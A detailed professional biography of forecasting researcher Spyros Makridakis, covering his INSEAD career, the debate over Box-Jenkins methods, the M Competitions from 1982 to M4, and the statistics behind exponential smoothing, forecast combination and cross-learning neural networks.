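# Spyros Makridakis: a professional biography, from INSEAD to the University of Nicosia

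## Education, INSEAD and the first study of forecast accuracy, 1960 to 1979

Spyros Makridakis (born 22 April 1941) is a Greek researcher who studies how to forecast quantities such as sales, prices or output. Forecasters know him mainly for the M Competitions, public tests that compare many methods' forecasts of the same data with the actual outcomes. In *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, the statistician Rob Hyndman credits the first competition, published in 1982, with shifting researchers' attention from the mathematical properties of models to which models forecast well.

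### Training and early posts

Makridakis sailed for Greece at the 1960 Olympics in Rome and took a diploma at the Graduate School of Industrial Studies in Piraeus in 1964. He went to New York after a sailing companion, the managing director of a large Greek company, advised him to study abroad, preferably business. In *Spyros Makridakis* (Fildes and Nikolopoulos, 2006), an interview recorded in Piraeus in October 2004, he said he arrived with almost no English and very little money. His Greek courses had given him a single book to memorise, but his first New York teacher handed out two to read within a week. He solved his money problems through computing, learning to program an early IBM machine with punched cards. He won a scholarship after six months and earned more by assisting professors with their consulting.

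Makridakis received an MBA from New York University in 1968 and a PhD in 1969. His two majors were statistics and management, which included a good deal of psychology. His doctorate was in management information systems, the computer systems that supply managers with data, and by his own account it did not involve forecasting.

His curriculum vitae, the University of Nicosia's *Spyros Makridakis*, lists an instructor's post at Fairleigh Dickinson University in 1969 and an assistant professorship at Rutgers in 1969–70, both in New Jersey. In 1970 he joined INSEAD, a business school at Fontainebleau in France, as an assistant professor. He became associate professor in 1972 and professor in 1976, and during these years he also had visiting spells in Berlin, at Stanford and at MIT. The American posts probably did come before INSEAD, although the introduction to the 2006 interview calls INSEAD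 his first academic appointment. The CV gives ranks and dates for them, and Makridakis says in the interview that he had been teaching since 1968.

### A course nobody wanted

Makridakis taught statistics at INSEAD. The school also needed someone to teach forecasting, but no professor wanted to, so he and his colleague Steven Wheelwright ended up teaching it. They found no textbook that would support the course, so they wrote *Forecasting Methods for Management*, published in 1973.

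Earlier books on forecasting each kept to one approach. Robert Brown's covered exponential smoothing, George Box and Gwilym Jenkins's covered the statistical procedure named after them, and others covered only judgement or the forecasting of technology. Makridakis and Wheelwright treated all of these as competing ways of doing the same job, so readers could now ask which method suited a given problem. They wrote for managers and students without much mathematics. Before Wiley accepted the manuscript, some editors had asked what field it belonged to. In *How did it all begin (IIF/ISF and the JF/IJF)?*, Makridakis (2020) recalls that the book sold extremely well "for a field that did not exist at that time". It went through five editions and, according to INSEAD's *Spyros Makridakis*, sold more than 120,000 copies in twelve languages.

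A second textbook, *Forecasting: Methods and Applications*, followed in 1978. It had the same plan but a more statistical treatment for academic readers. In December of that year, Makridakis (1978) wrote in *Time-Series Analysis and Forecasting* that forecasting had "clearly become a field in its own right". If both of his statements are right, the field formed within about five years, partly because of his own textbooks.

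INSEAD was then a young school with little interest in research. Makridakis told Fildes and Nikolopoulos that for ten or fifteen years he published more than the rest of the faculty put together, a claim that rests on his word alone. Getting a paper typed was a struggle, and revising one meant using scissors and glue. But because hardly anyone else was doing research, there was plenty of money for it. Claude Faucheux, the director of research, protected his time and found the funds to employ Michèle Hibon as his full-time research assistant almost from his arrival. Hibon did much of the time-consuming computation in the studies that followed. Computer memory and disk space were so limited that the two would leave programs running all weekend to have results on Monday morning. INSEAD also twice gave Makridakis its Best Teacher Award.

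### The methods, and how to score them

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a firm's monthly sales. The simplest way to forecast the next value is the naive method, which assumes it will equal the last one. A version called Naive 2 adjusts for the season first. For example, a firm's sales might usually be 10% above average in May and 10% below average in June. If May sales are 110, Naive 2 divides 110 by 1.1 to get 100, carries the 100 forward, and multiplies it by 0.9 to forecast 90 for June.

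Exponential smoothing moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest observed value:

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + \alpha\,(X_t - F_t)$$

Here $X_t$ is the latest value, $F_t$ is its forecast, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is 0.3, the last forecast was 100 and the actual value was 110, the next forecast is 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 103. Because each forecast includes the one before it, the method averages all past values, giving older ones less weight. With a weight of 0.3, the latest value gets 30% of the total weight, the one before it 21%, and the one before that 14.7%. A weight of 1 gives the naive forecast. The analyst usually chooses the weight that would have produced the smallest squared errors on past data.

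The Box-Jenkins method is far more elaborate. Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, set out its basic equation, in which each value depends on earlier values and on earlier errors:

$$x_t = \phi_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p x_{t-p} + e_t - \theta_1 e_{t-1} - \dots - \theta_q e_{t-q}$$

The analyst must first make the series stationary, which means removing any drift in its average level and any change in the size of its swings. Box and Jenkins recommended removing drift by differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one, and evening out the swings by taking logarithms or powers. Next the analyst studies how strongly values at different distances in time correlate to decide how many past values ($p$) and past errors ($q$) to include in the model. A computer then estimates the coefficients. Finally the analyst checks whether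 the leftover errors look random and, if they do not, chooses another model and repeats the work. An expert who later applied the method to 111 series needed about an hour for each. These models are called ARIMA models.

Box and Jenkins's 1970 book was highly regarded. Denise Osborn, a graduate student in Sydney in about 1971, recalls that it was already clear the book would be a watershed. Anderson (1977), in *The Box-Jenkins Approach to Time Series Analysis*, warned that the method took considerable skill, but thought it essential for anyone working with time series to know something about it because it could improve on simpler procedures.

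There was also a mathematical reason for this confidence. Exponential smoothing is a special case of the ARIMA family. If the change in the series is $e_t - \theta e_{t-1}$, the forecast for the next period is $X_t - \theta e_t$. Since the error $e_t$ is $X_t - F_t$, this forecast equals $(1-\theta)X_t + \theta F_t$, which is exponential smoothing with a weight of $1-\theta$. It seems that an analyst who can choose from the whole family should do at least as well as one restricted to a single member.

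Whether that holds in practice depends on out-of-sample accuracy, which is how close the forecasts come to data not used to build the method. The tester hides the last stretch of each series, forecasts it from the rest, and measures the errors. Several M Competitions measured them with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. For one forecast, it is 200 times the absolute error, divided by the sum of the actual value and the forecast. A forecast of 100 for an actual value of 110 scores 200 × 10 / 210, or about 9.5%. The tester averages these scores over many forecasts. Swapping the two numbers leaves the score unchanged, whereas the ordinary percentage error, which divides by the actual value alone, would rise from 9.1% to 10%.

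### The executive and the 111 series

The study that made Makridakis controversial began with a consulting job. An executive who had taken his forecasting course asked him to advise the company, and Makridakis found that the man was not using Box-Jenkins. The executive said he used decomposition, which splits a series into parts such as trend and season, because he could explain it to his boss and could not explain Box-Jenkins. Makridakis still believed, as he says academics generally did, that Box-Jenkins was the most accurate method available, so he set out to measure how much accuracy a company loses by choosing a method its managers understand.

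Makridakis and Hibon started with simulated series, on which simple exponential smoothing was more accurate than Box-Jenkins. They did not publish, because anyone could have said that they had generated series to suit the result. Makridakis then used his consulting contacts to collect 111 real series, and they tested methods ranging from the naive ones through exponential smoothing to the most complex procedures. Accuracy did not improve with complexity. By his account, they spent a very long time checking for mistakes, because he did not believe that Box-Jenkins could do worse than Naive 2. They were reassured when they searched the literature and found several little-known studies with similar findings.

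They sent the paper to the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, which rejected it. Makridakis told Fildes and Nikolopoulos that the reviewers and editor found no fault with the methodology but said the results made no sense. He had been reading Thomas Kuhn, the historian who argued that scientists resist findings that do not fit their shared assumptions, and he saw the rejection as an example of this. The account comes only from Makridakis, nearly thirty years later, and the reviewers might describe their reasons differently.

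The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published the paper in 1979 as *Accuracy of Forecasting*, together with the discussion at the society's meeting. Besides the comparison, Makridakis and Hibon surveyed past research on accuracy, tried to reconcile three major studies with conflicting conclusions, and fitted regression equations relating accuracy to the characteristics of each series. When they replotted the 1979 errors in 1997, using the ordinary percentage error, exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data was more accurate than Box-Jenkins overall and at most forecast horizons. Naive 2 was also more accurate than Box-Jenkins, by a smaller margin, so the executive had probably lost no accuracy.

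In *M4 Forecasting Competition* on R-bloggers, Hyndman calls Makridakis and Hibon's paper the first serious attempt at a large empirical evaluation of forecasting methods. This somewhat understates the work of Paul Newbold and Clive Granger, who had compared methods on 106 time series in 1974, though Makridakis and Hibon tested many more methods.

### The argument at the Royal Statistical Society

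The critics' best evidence was Newbold and Granger's study. They had presented it to the same society, using nearly as many series, and had found Box-Jenkins to be the most accurate single method. They had also found that combining methods, by averaging their forecasts, improved accuracy. Maurice Priestley, a leading time series theorist, objected even to that, arguing that if the Box-Jenkins model was adequate, its forecast was already optimal and averaging could not improve it.

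Priestley applied the same reasoning at the 1979 meeting, arguing that a technique's performance depends on the model the series follows, the analyst's ability to identify and fit that model, and the measure of accuracy. On this view, a bad result for Box-Jenkins mainly shows that someone chose the wrong model. The argument has force, because exponential smoothing belongs to the ARIMA family and a good analyst should have picked it wherever it fitted. W. G. Gilchrist wondered whether the problem was how the authors had obtained the initial errors. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins, "if properly applied", could do worse than so many simple methods, and suspected that the difference was due to skill, since "these authors are more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins".

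Chatfield's remark was rude, but the study was open to that criticism. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) do not count it as a true competition because the researchers supplied all the methods themselves. No outside expert had applied Box-Jenkins to the 111 series. Makridakis had published an article on the method with Wheelwright in 1972, but that does not prove he applied it well. However, he had started from the question of what a company should buy, and a method that fails when used by a professor who has written about it would be a poor buy for most companies.

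Makridakis and Hibon replied just as bluntly. They told Priestley he had to accept that the evidence disagreed with his theory, and Hyndman quotes them advising Chatfield to read some psychology and learn about biases. Makridakis remembered the evening as an attack from all sides. It hurt him that Priestley and James Durbin, whom he regarded as close to gods, told him he was not a good statistician. Durbin also made at least one constructive comment, suggesting that they seasonally adjust the data before applying Box-Jenkins, as they had done for the simple methods.

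Makridakis and Hibon tried this in 1997 on a much larger set of 1,001 series and found a small, consistent improvement that was not statistically significant. On 111 of those series, an automatic Box-Jenkins program forecast about as accurately as an expert who had modelled each one by hand, so poor skill does not seem to explain the method's poor results. They traced most of the problem to differencing, which projects recent trends forward as if they would last. When they replaced it with trends that fade over time, models of the same family forecast more accurately than those the Box-Jenkins procedure selected. The critics were therefore partly right, since the fault lay in the standard procedure for applying the models rather than in the models themselves.

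Makridakis accepts Newbold and Granger's result. He told Fildes and Nikolopoulos that sophisticated methods are more accurate on some data, including Newbold and Granger's, but that the differences are small and do not persist, particularly when large cyclical changes occur. His general explanation is that complex methods are designed to separate the pattern in a series from the noise, but the pattern they find often does not last. Simple methods stay close to the basic pattern, so they lose less accuracy when conditions change. This explanation fits the 1997 finding about trends reasonably well.

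Other defenders of Box-Jenkins questioned how much such comparisons could show. *In defense of ARIMA modeling*, a reply to a 1986 study of department-store sales, objects that the sample was too small to support the study's conclusion and that the test left out the method's ability to use information beyond a single series' own past. Makridakis names Chatfield among the statisticians who eventually accepted the empirical findings. But Fildes and Makridakis (1995) traced citations sixteen years after the meeting in *The Impact of Empirical Accuracy Studies On Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, and found that little theoretical work had taken those findings into account.

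The objection about skill was still unresolved in 1979, and the same two people could not have settled it with further analysis of the same 111 series. Makridakis decided to collect more series and have the best statisticians he could find produce the forecasts. This project became the first M Competition.

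## The forecasting institute, two journals and the first three M Competitions, 1979 to 2005

In June 1981, Makridakis submitted the results of the first M Competition to a journal he had just founded. Two of his eight co-authors, Robert Carbone and Robert Fildes, had helped him start both the journal and a professional society for forecasters.

### The dinner, the institute and the journals

In an account for the International Institute of Forecasters, Makridakis traces all of this to a dinner in the late 1970s with an editor who was visiting him at INSEAD. The editor came from the British office of Wiley, which published *Forecasting Methods for Management*. Makridakis came away believing that managers were eager to learn about forecasting and that Wiley would like more books on it, perhaps even a journal. He recalls being a young assistant professor at the time, but his CV lists him as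 a full professor from 1976, so the smaller details of his account may be unreliable.

Few people were publishing on forecasting as a subject of its own. Makridakis picked three possible partners: Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, Carbone of Laval University in Quebec, and Fildes of Manchester Business School. He knew none of them well and later said he had chosen them partly by instinct. He telephoned them, the four met in London in 1979, and they first decided to establish the International Institute of Forecasters (IIF). The institute held its first International Symposium on Forecasting in Quebec City in 1981. Makridakis was its president from 1984 to 1986 and chaired the symposia in Paris in 1986 and Delphi in 1990.

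Wiley published the *Journal of Forecasting*, whose first issue came out in 1982. Makridakis was its founding editor-in-chief from 1981 to 1984. The founders then quarrelled with Wiley and started the *International Journal of Forecasting* with North-Holland. Makridakis was its founding editor-in-chief from 1985 to 1988, when Fildes took over. Sources differ on some of the editorship dates, and those given here follow his CV (Makridakis, 2025), which also lists him as an editor of the second journal until 2001.

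Makridakis later told Fildes and Nikolopoulos that forcing the break had been "a big mistake" and that the founders had been young and opinionated. Fildes replied that having two journals had benefited the field, even if this had happened by accident. Makridakis answered "maybe", and said that the *Strategic Management Journal* had become better established because its field had just one journal. Neither of them explained what the quarrel had been about.

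### The first competition: experts run their own methods

Critics in 1979 had blamed the poor results of Box-Jenkins on the people applying it. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues therefore had experts do the forecasting for *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (1982). Allan Andersen of the University of Sydney did the Box-Jenkins modelling. Other participants included Emanuel Parzen, an American time series theorist, and Rudolf Lewandowski, who had developed a commercial forecasting system in Germany. Hyndman calls this the first true forecasting competition because anyone could submit forecasts, but Makridakis recalls that the participants in the first three competitions were mainly people he knew and had invited.

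The organisers collected 1,001 series (617 monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly) from firms, industries and whole countries. They held back the last 18 months, eight quarters or six years of each series and compared how well 24 methods, counting variants, forecast the withheld values. Andersen needed more than an hour for each series, so all 1,001 would have taken him about six months of full-time work. Makridakis therefore allowed the Box-Jenkins, Parzen and Lewandowski methods to be tested on only 111 of the series, which he chose by taking every ninth one from a random starting point.

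Box-Jenkins again had no clear advantage. The organisers ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks. Over all the data, the average rank of simple exponential smoothing, applied after seasonal adjustment, did not differ significantly from that of any of the seven more elaborate methods they compared it with, including Box-Jenkins. According to Makridakis, Andersen admitted that his method was no better than simple exponential smoothing. This largely answered the objection about skill. However, the simple method had only matched the more elaborate ones, and Makridakis and colleagues concluded that no single method was best.

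The differences between methods were often significant within particular types of data. Simple exponential smoothing did badly on yearly series, which tend to have strong trends, because it cannot project a trend. Holt's method, which adds a trend to exponential smoothing, was among the best on yearly series. Simple methods generally did much better on data from individual firms, and sophisticated methods were at their best on data about national economies. Parzen's sophisticated method fitted this pattern, with an average percentage error of 18.4% on the firm data and 11.2% on the national data. Lewandowski's method, also sophisticated, did the reverse, with errors of 13.7% and 18.2%. Each average covers only about 35 series.

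Rankings also changed with the measure of accuracy. Carbone's automatic method had one of the best average squared errors on the 1,001 series and one of the worst on the 111. Average squared error is a poor way to compare methods across series because the series with the largest numbers dominate the average. Recording a firm's sales in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, for example, multiplies its squared errors by a million.

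### The 1983 commentaries

The 1982 paper contained dozens of tables and little interpretation, partly to avoid bias but mainly because its nine authors, many of whom had a stake in particular methods, could not agree. Six of the nine were editors or associate editors of the journal that printed the paper, so it badly needed independent discussion. In *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, Armstrong and Lusk (1983) gathered responses from seven outside experts.

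Robert McLaughlin, a forecaster with over 30 years' experience, measured how much of the actual change in each series the methods had predicted. On 68 monthly series, forecast up to a year ahead, the naive method had an average error of 20.0%. Because that method predicts no change, this is also the average size of the change. The best method, a form of exponential smoothing that adjusts its own weight, predicted 38% of the change, which means an error of about 12.4%. But when McLaughlin instead used Naive 2, which adjusts for seasonality, as the benchmark, only six of the 15 methods beat it, because most of the change the methods had predicted was seasonal.

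Paul Newbold, whose own study with Granger had favoured Box-Jenkins, titled his comment "The Competition to End all Competitions". He admired the effort but objected that 22 of the 24 methods had run with no human thought. He argued that a sensible forecaster starts by plotting the data and looking for freak values, and also knows something about the business. As his title suggested, he wanted researchers to study single forecasting problems in depth instead of running more competitions.

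Newbold also had an explanation for how ARIMA models could lose to exponential smoothing, which is itself a type of ARIMA model. When this happened in his work with Granger, the cause was often a few freak values that had led the analyst to choose the wrong model. If so, the problem lies in choosing the model, which even an expert can get wrong.

David Pack, a Box-Jenkins forecaster at the chemical company Union Carbide, defended the hour spent on each series. He wrote that nobody could do that for 1,001 series in two months, but that a company with a few very important series should be glad to pay for it. He also faulted the organisers for making all their forecasts of a series from a single starting date, because the errors in such forecasts tend to be correlated. Pack applied one Box-Jenkins model to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers from seven successive months. The average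 squared error over the following year ranged from 83 to 196, so the choice of starting date could more than double it. The large number of series reduces this problem for the overall averages, but the problem remains serious for the smaller groups.

### M2: information from inside the companies

Makridakis next responded to the complaint that the forecasters had worked without background information on the data. In the second competition, M2, they could learn about the businesses and had to forecast values that were not yet known. Four companies supplied 23 series, and the organisers added six on the wider economy. The companies multiplied their figures by a constant, which hid the true amounts but left percentage errors unchanged.

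The competition compared five human forecasters, who could add their own judgement to a statistical method, with 11 automatic methods. The forecasters received the first data in the summer of 1987 and could question the companies through an intermediary. They received updated figures in October and submitted their forecasts by the end of November. A year later the organisers sent them an analysis of their errors, and they forecast again. The final evaluation was not possible until 1991, when the figures up to December 1990 were available.

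The organisers reported in 1993 that the results were statistically identical to those of the first competition. On this evidence, background information and feedback gave the forecasters no clear advantage over simple automatic methods. The test was small, though, and Chatfield, who praised its design, thought the participants still had less access than a forecaster inside a company would have. M2 is therefore reasonable evidence about outside experts but much weaker evidence about a firm's own staff. It also partly answered Newbold's call for close study of individual cases.

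### M3: more series and newer methods

M2's 29 series were too few to support many general conclusions about methods, and by the 1990s researchers had new methods to test. Makridakis and Hibon returned to a large scale for M3, published in 2000, with 3,003 series and 24 methods. The series comprised 1,428 monthly, 756 quarterly, 645 yearly and 174 others. The organisers set minimum lengths, such as 48 observations for a monthly series, to give the more complex methods enough data. They used sMAPE as one of five measures of accuracy.

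The most accurate method was Theta, developed by the Greek researchers Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Kostas Nikolopoulos. It amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. Its errors were about 4% smaller than those of a benchmark that averaged three kinds of exponential smoothing, enough to reduce an average error of 13.5% to about 13%. Makridakis and Hibon again concluded that complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.

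M3 barely tested neural networks, one of the newer approaches, in which computer models learn patterns from examples. The organisers had invited researchers who worked on them, but only one took part, with poor results. Most of the others stayed away because so many series would have needed too much computing. Hibon later helped run a separate competition for neural networks on 111 series from M3's sources. The best networks roughly matched the best established methods but needed much more computing.

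Researchers continued to use the M3 data as a standard test. Hyndman, who later edited the *International Journal of Forecasting*, has said it is difficult to publish a new method there unless it can compete with the original M3 entries.

### Why a close fit can forecast badly

Makridakis's explanation for these results is that a model fitted very closely to past data also fits things that will not recur, including noise. Suppose a firm sells 100, 104, 98 and 102 units in four months, varying at random around a steady level. A cubic curve can pass exactly through all four points, but extending it gives a forecast of 136 for the fifth month. The plain average, which fits none of the points exactly, gives 101. Statisticians call fitting noise in this way overfitting.

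The other part of his explanation is that real patterns often do not last. Makridakis and colleagues suspected as early as 1982 that some sophisticated methods projected too much trend. Everette Gardner, a naval officer and forecasting researcher who wrote one of the 1983 commentaries, thought Lewandowski's method did best at long horizons because it usually made the trend fade. Preliminary work for the 1982 paper also showed no sign that longer series led to better relative performance, which makes sense if old patterns stop holding.

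Changing patterns probably explain more of the Box-Jenkins results than noise does, because Andersen deliberately kept his models small, and a model with few coefficients can fit little noise. The psychologist Lola Lopes suggested in her commentary that each method rests on an implicit assumption about what series are like. Simple assumptions are roughly right for many series, while elaborate ones improve forecasts where they are correct and worsen them elsewhere. This is compatible with Makridakis's account and also explains why complex methods sometimes forecast better.

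Makridakis told Fildes and Nikolopoulos that theorists should look for the degree of fit that gives the best forecasts, since fitting too loosely is also a mistake. Fildes was not entirely satisfied, and said that forecasters had merely replaced fitting with forecasting and now assumed that whatever had forecast well before would do so again. The objection is fair, because that assumption also relies on the future resembling the past. But a method that has forecast well has at least been tested on data that were not used to fit it.

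### Why averaging helps

Combination was the competitions' most practical finding. Suppose that two methods forecast 90 and 112, and the actual value turns out to be 100. They miss by 10 and 12, but their average, 101, misses by only 1, because the errors lie on opposite sides and largely cancel. If the forecasts had been 110 and 112, the average would have missed by 11, which is worse than the better forecast. Averaging does not always beat the best single method. What it does guarantee is an error no larger than the average of the separate errors:

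$$\left|\frac{F_1+F_2}{2}-X\right| \le \frac{|F_1-X|+|F_2-X|}{2}$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the forecasts and $X$ is the actual value. This helps a forecaster who cannot tell in advance which method will be best.

The benefit depends on how different the methods are. If $n$ unbiased methods have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average's error is

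$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

With six methods and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, averaging reduces the variance by a sixth and the typical error by about 9%. With no correlation, the typical error would fall by 59%. The main combination in the 1982 competition averaged six fairly similar methods, five of them forms of exponential smoothing, but it still did better overall than the individual methods in it. Michael Geurts, another of the 1983 commentators, reasonably asked why the organisers had left Box-Jenkins and the other sophisticated methods out of the combination.

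The organisers also tried a combination that weighted the same six methods according to their errors on past data. It did well, but not as well as the plain average. Geurts was surprised, since the calculation should have produced equal weights if equal weights were best. Overfitting is again the likely reason, because weights calculated from a short record of errors partly reflect chance.

Gardner was less impressed by combining forecasts. The simple average of six methods had the best ranks and percentage errors, but Holt's method did about as well on the median error and better on squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. He attributed this to two methods in the average that ignored trends, and he thought that running six methods was too much trouble for the gain. His advice may have been better than the organisers' for a company mainly concerned with avoiding large errors.

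### Converts and the 2005 vote

Makridakis names Keith Ord, another prominent statistician, as a sceptic who changed his mind as Chatfield had, and both men became his co-authors on M2. He said that most theoretical statisticians rejected the findings, and that this was the biggest shock of his research career. He placed his hopes in newcomers because "you cannot change the old guard".

He also criticized his fellow forecasters. The 1983 symposium in Philadelphia had attracted about 1,000 people, but by the time of the interview Fildes thought the institute could expect around 350 at most. Makridakis blamed a lack of new ideas. Forecasters were still telling companies to use simple methods and to combine them when in doubt, which companies could do with little expert help. In his view, the field had added little of practical use in 25 years.

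In 2005, at the IIF's symposium in San Antonio, the 1982 paper won a vote for the favourite forecasting paper of the previous 25 years. Makridakis called this his "greatest vindication" and took it to mean that most academics now accepted his work. The vote was held at the conference of a society he had helped to found, so it is better evidence of forecasters' opinions than of statisticians'.

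## Business, uncertainty and the University of Nicosia, 1998 to 2026

In 1998, after 30 years of teaching, Makridakis partly retired from INSEAD because he wanted a change. He became chairman of TelePassport, a Greek telecommunications company, then of the property developer Lamda Development (2000 to 2004) and the yacht company PrivatSea (2004 to 2008). His CV also lists him as vice-chairman of PRODEA, a large Greek property trust, from 2009 to 2024. He remained a research professor at INSEAD until 2006, when he became emeritus.

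When Fildes and Nikolopoulos asked Makridakis how often his forecasting ideas were relevant in business, he replied, "Not much, not much!" He had found that managers made decisions very fast, often for personal or political reasons. They wanted forecasts to reduce their uncertainty, whereas he thought a good forecaster should increase it. As chairman, he tried to keep alternative plans ready, but people felt threatened when he told them most plans do not succeed.

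### Planning without good forecasts

Makridakis had been writing about this problem long before he went into business. In 1981 he and Robin Hogarth, a psychologist then at INSEAD, published a review, "Forecasting and Planning". They argued that forecasts for two or more years ahead were usually poor and that human judgement was too biased to correct them, so planners should not rely on forecasts coming true. Makridakis's favourite example from this work was the stock market, where an average of all shares, or a random selection, did better than most professional fund managers.

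Another of his 1981 articles was titled "If We Cannot Forecast How Can We Plan?" He answered that question at length in his book *Forecasting, Planning and Strategy for the 21st Century* (1990), arguing that managers can still plan if they separate what they can forecast, such as long-term trends, from what they cannot, such as the timing of recessions. He met the problem as a consultant to a whisky company, which had to decide how much to put in barrels for sale 12 to 20 years later. He also found that managers expected the latest boom or recession to last forever, and tried to make them prepare for the opposite. The book sold fewer copies than his textbooks, but he was especially fond of it.

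*Dance with Chance* (2009), written with Hogarth and Anil Gaba, presented the argument to general readers, with evidence from medicine, investment and business. It mainly argues that people gain more control over their lives by giving up the illusion that they can control or predict everything. For example, an investor who stops trying to pick winning shares can buy the whole market cheaply and will probably do better. The book distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The first is like the variation in a commuter's journey times, where statistics can help because past journeys show the range. The second is like a coconut falling on a tourist's head, which past records can't help predict, so the only defence is to be prepared for surprises in general.

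Makridakis developed the idea of the second kind with Nassim Taleb, whose book *The Black Swan* had praised the M Competitions. In 2009 they edited a set of papers for the *International Journal of Forecasting* on decisions under low predictability. They argued that most people wrongly believe that accurate forecasting is possible and that they can measure how uncertain a forecast is. They advised choosing strategies that do not depend on accurate forecasts. This is sensible but hard to apply, because protection costs money and deciding how much to buy requires at least a rough estimate of the risk.

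He later applied the same doubts to medicine. A 2014 article on high blood pressure examined the statistical and other weaknesses that lead new medical studies to overturn earlier ones.

### His own forecasts of oil and inflation

In his October 2004 interview, Makridakis said it was impossible to predict the unexpected, but that comparing a situation with a similar one in the past could help. He compared the rise in oil prices with that of the 1970s and said he would not be surprised by a price of $90 or $100 a barrel. He also had no doubt that high inflation would return, possibly above 10%, because growing demand from China and India would exceed supply.

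The oil forecast was good. The American benchmark price passed $90 in late 2007, peaked at about $145 in July 2008, and fell below $40 by the end of that year. It averaged between $90 and $100 in every year from 2011 to 2014. However, he may have made the forecast later than it appears. He said the price could rise another 40%, which gives $90 to $100 only from a starting price of $65 to $70. Oil first reached that price in 2005, so he probably revised the figures before the interview appeared in 2006.

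The inflation forecast was much less accurate. Makridakis said that the world was "very close to the point" at which inflation would grow rapidly. American inflation reached only 5.6% in 2008 and was below zero a year later. High inflation returned in 2022, when it peaked at 9.1% in the United States and at more than 10% in Britain and the euro area. Supply shortages were part of the cause, as he had expected, but they followed a pandemic and a war. He had said that the only question was when and had given no date, so his forecast could never be proved wrong.

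### Neapolis and Nicosia

Makridakis returned to full-time academic work in Cyprus. He was rector of Neapolis University in Paphos from June 2014 to May 2017, then became a professor at the University of Nicosia and director of its Institute for the Future. There he founded the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center, which runs the M Competitions, holds conferences on them, publishes the results and teaches courses in applied forecasting. In 2026 his University of Nicosia staff page is titled *Professor Emeritus Spyridon Makridakis*, but its text still describes him as a professor and the institute's director.

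### Machine learning on 1,045 series

His first large study at Nicosia tested machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of applying a fixed formula. It began when he and two colleagues doubted a 2017 article that reported very accurate forecasts of stock prices. They wrote to both authors and the journal's editor, but never received the information they needed to repeat the work.

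In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) therefore ran their own comparison of eight statistical methods and ten machine learning ones, using 1,045 monthly series from M3 and holding back the last 18 months of each. For forecasts one month ahead, every statistical method except Naive 2 had a lower sMAPE than every machine learning method. They then tested the two best machine learning methods, both neural networks, over all 18 months. The table gives the results for the better network and four statistical methods.

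| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Computing time (naive method = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 10.89% | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Average of three exponential smoothing methods | 10.97% | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.28% | 0.89 | 73.5 |
| Best neural network | 12.09% | 0.93 | 141.9 |
| Naive 2 | 12.77% | 1.05 | 1.5 |

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a method's average error by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the same series' past data. According to the paper's abstract, the statistical methods were more accurate on both measures and at all horizons. This slightly overstates the result, because the best network's overall MASE of 0.93 was better than that of simple exponential smoothing (0.97) and Holt's method (0.94).

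The networks' main weakness was overfitting. Another kind of neural network fitted the past data most closely but was among the less accurate forecasters. ARIMA had also overfitted in earlier studies, but in this one it had the best MASE of all the methods. Makridakis and colleagues attribute its improvement mainly to automatic programs that penalise a model for each extra coefficient.

The comparison put machine learning at a disadvantage in one respect, because each network was trained on a single series with between 63 and 108 months of data, which is very little for a method with so many adjustable weights. Makridakis and his co-authors acknowledged that longer series might favour the networks. They did not foresee how much difference it would make to train one network on thousands of short series together.

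### M4 and cross-learning

That study appeared in March 2018, while M4 was under way. The competition ran from January to the end of May and offered €27,000 in prizes, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. It used 100,000 series, including 48,000 monthly, 24,000 quarterly and 23,000 yearly ones. Entrants could also submit prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the actual value 95% of the time. Of the 248 people who took part, 50 submitted results for every series, according to the university's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. The final paper, *The M4 Competition: 100,000 time series and 61 forecasting methods* (2020), covered 61 methods, including the organisers' own benchmarks.

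The organisers had wrongly predicted that complex methods would again be no more accurate than simple ones. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with an average sMAPE of 11.4%, against 12.6% for the benchmark, the average of three exponential smoothing methods. He beat the benchmark by more than 9%, whereas the winner of M3 had beaten it by about 4%.

Smyl (2019), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes a combination of the two approaches. Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, set out its steps. Exponential smoothing first estimates the current level of each series after removing the season:

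$$l_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the latest value, $s_t$ its seasonal factor, $l_t$ the level and $\alpha$ the smoothing weight. The program divides recent values by the level and the seasonal factors, which puts all series on the same scale. A neural network then predicts how the series will grow, and the program multiplies that prediction by the level and the seasonal factor. If the level is 200, the network predicts growth of 5% by December, and December sales are usually 20% above average, the December forecast is 200 × 1.05 × 1.2 = 252. The final forecast averages several versions of the model.

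Each series has its own level and seasonal factors, but the network learns from many series at once, which is called cross-learning. Even if all 48,000 monthly series in M4 had only the minimum length of 42 months, together they would contain about two million values, enough to train a network that would badly overfit any one of them. The network can learn, for example, how quickly growth usually fades, which is rarely clear from one short series.

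The runner-up method, from the universities of A Coruña and Monash, also used cross-learning. It took a weighted average of forecasts from eight mostly statistical methods. A machine learning program set the weights for each series based on features such as the strength of its trend. Calculated weights had done worse than a plain average in the first M Competition, but they worked here, where the program had 100,000 series to learn from.

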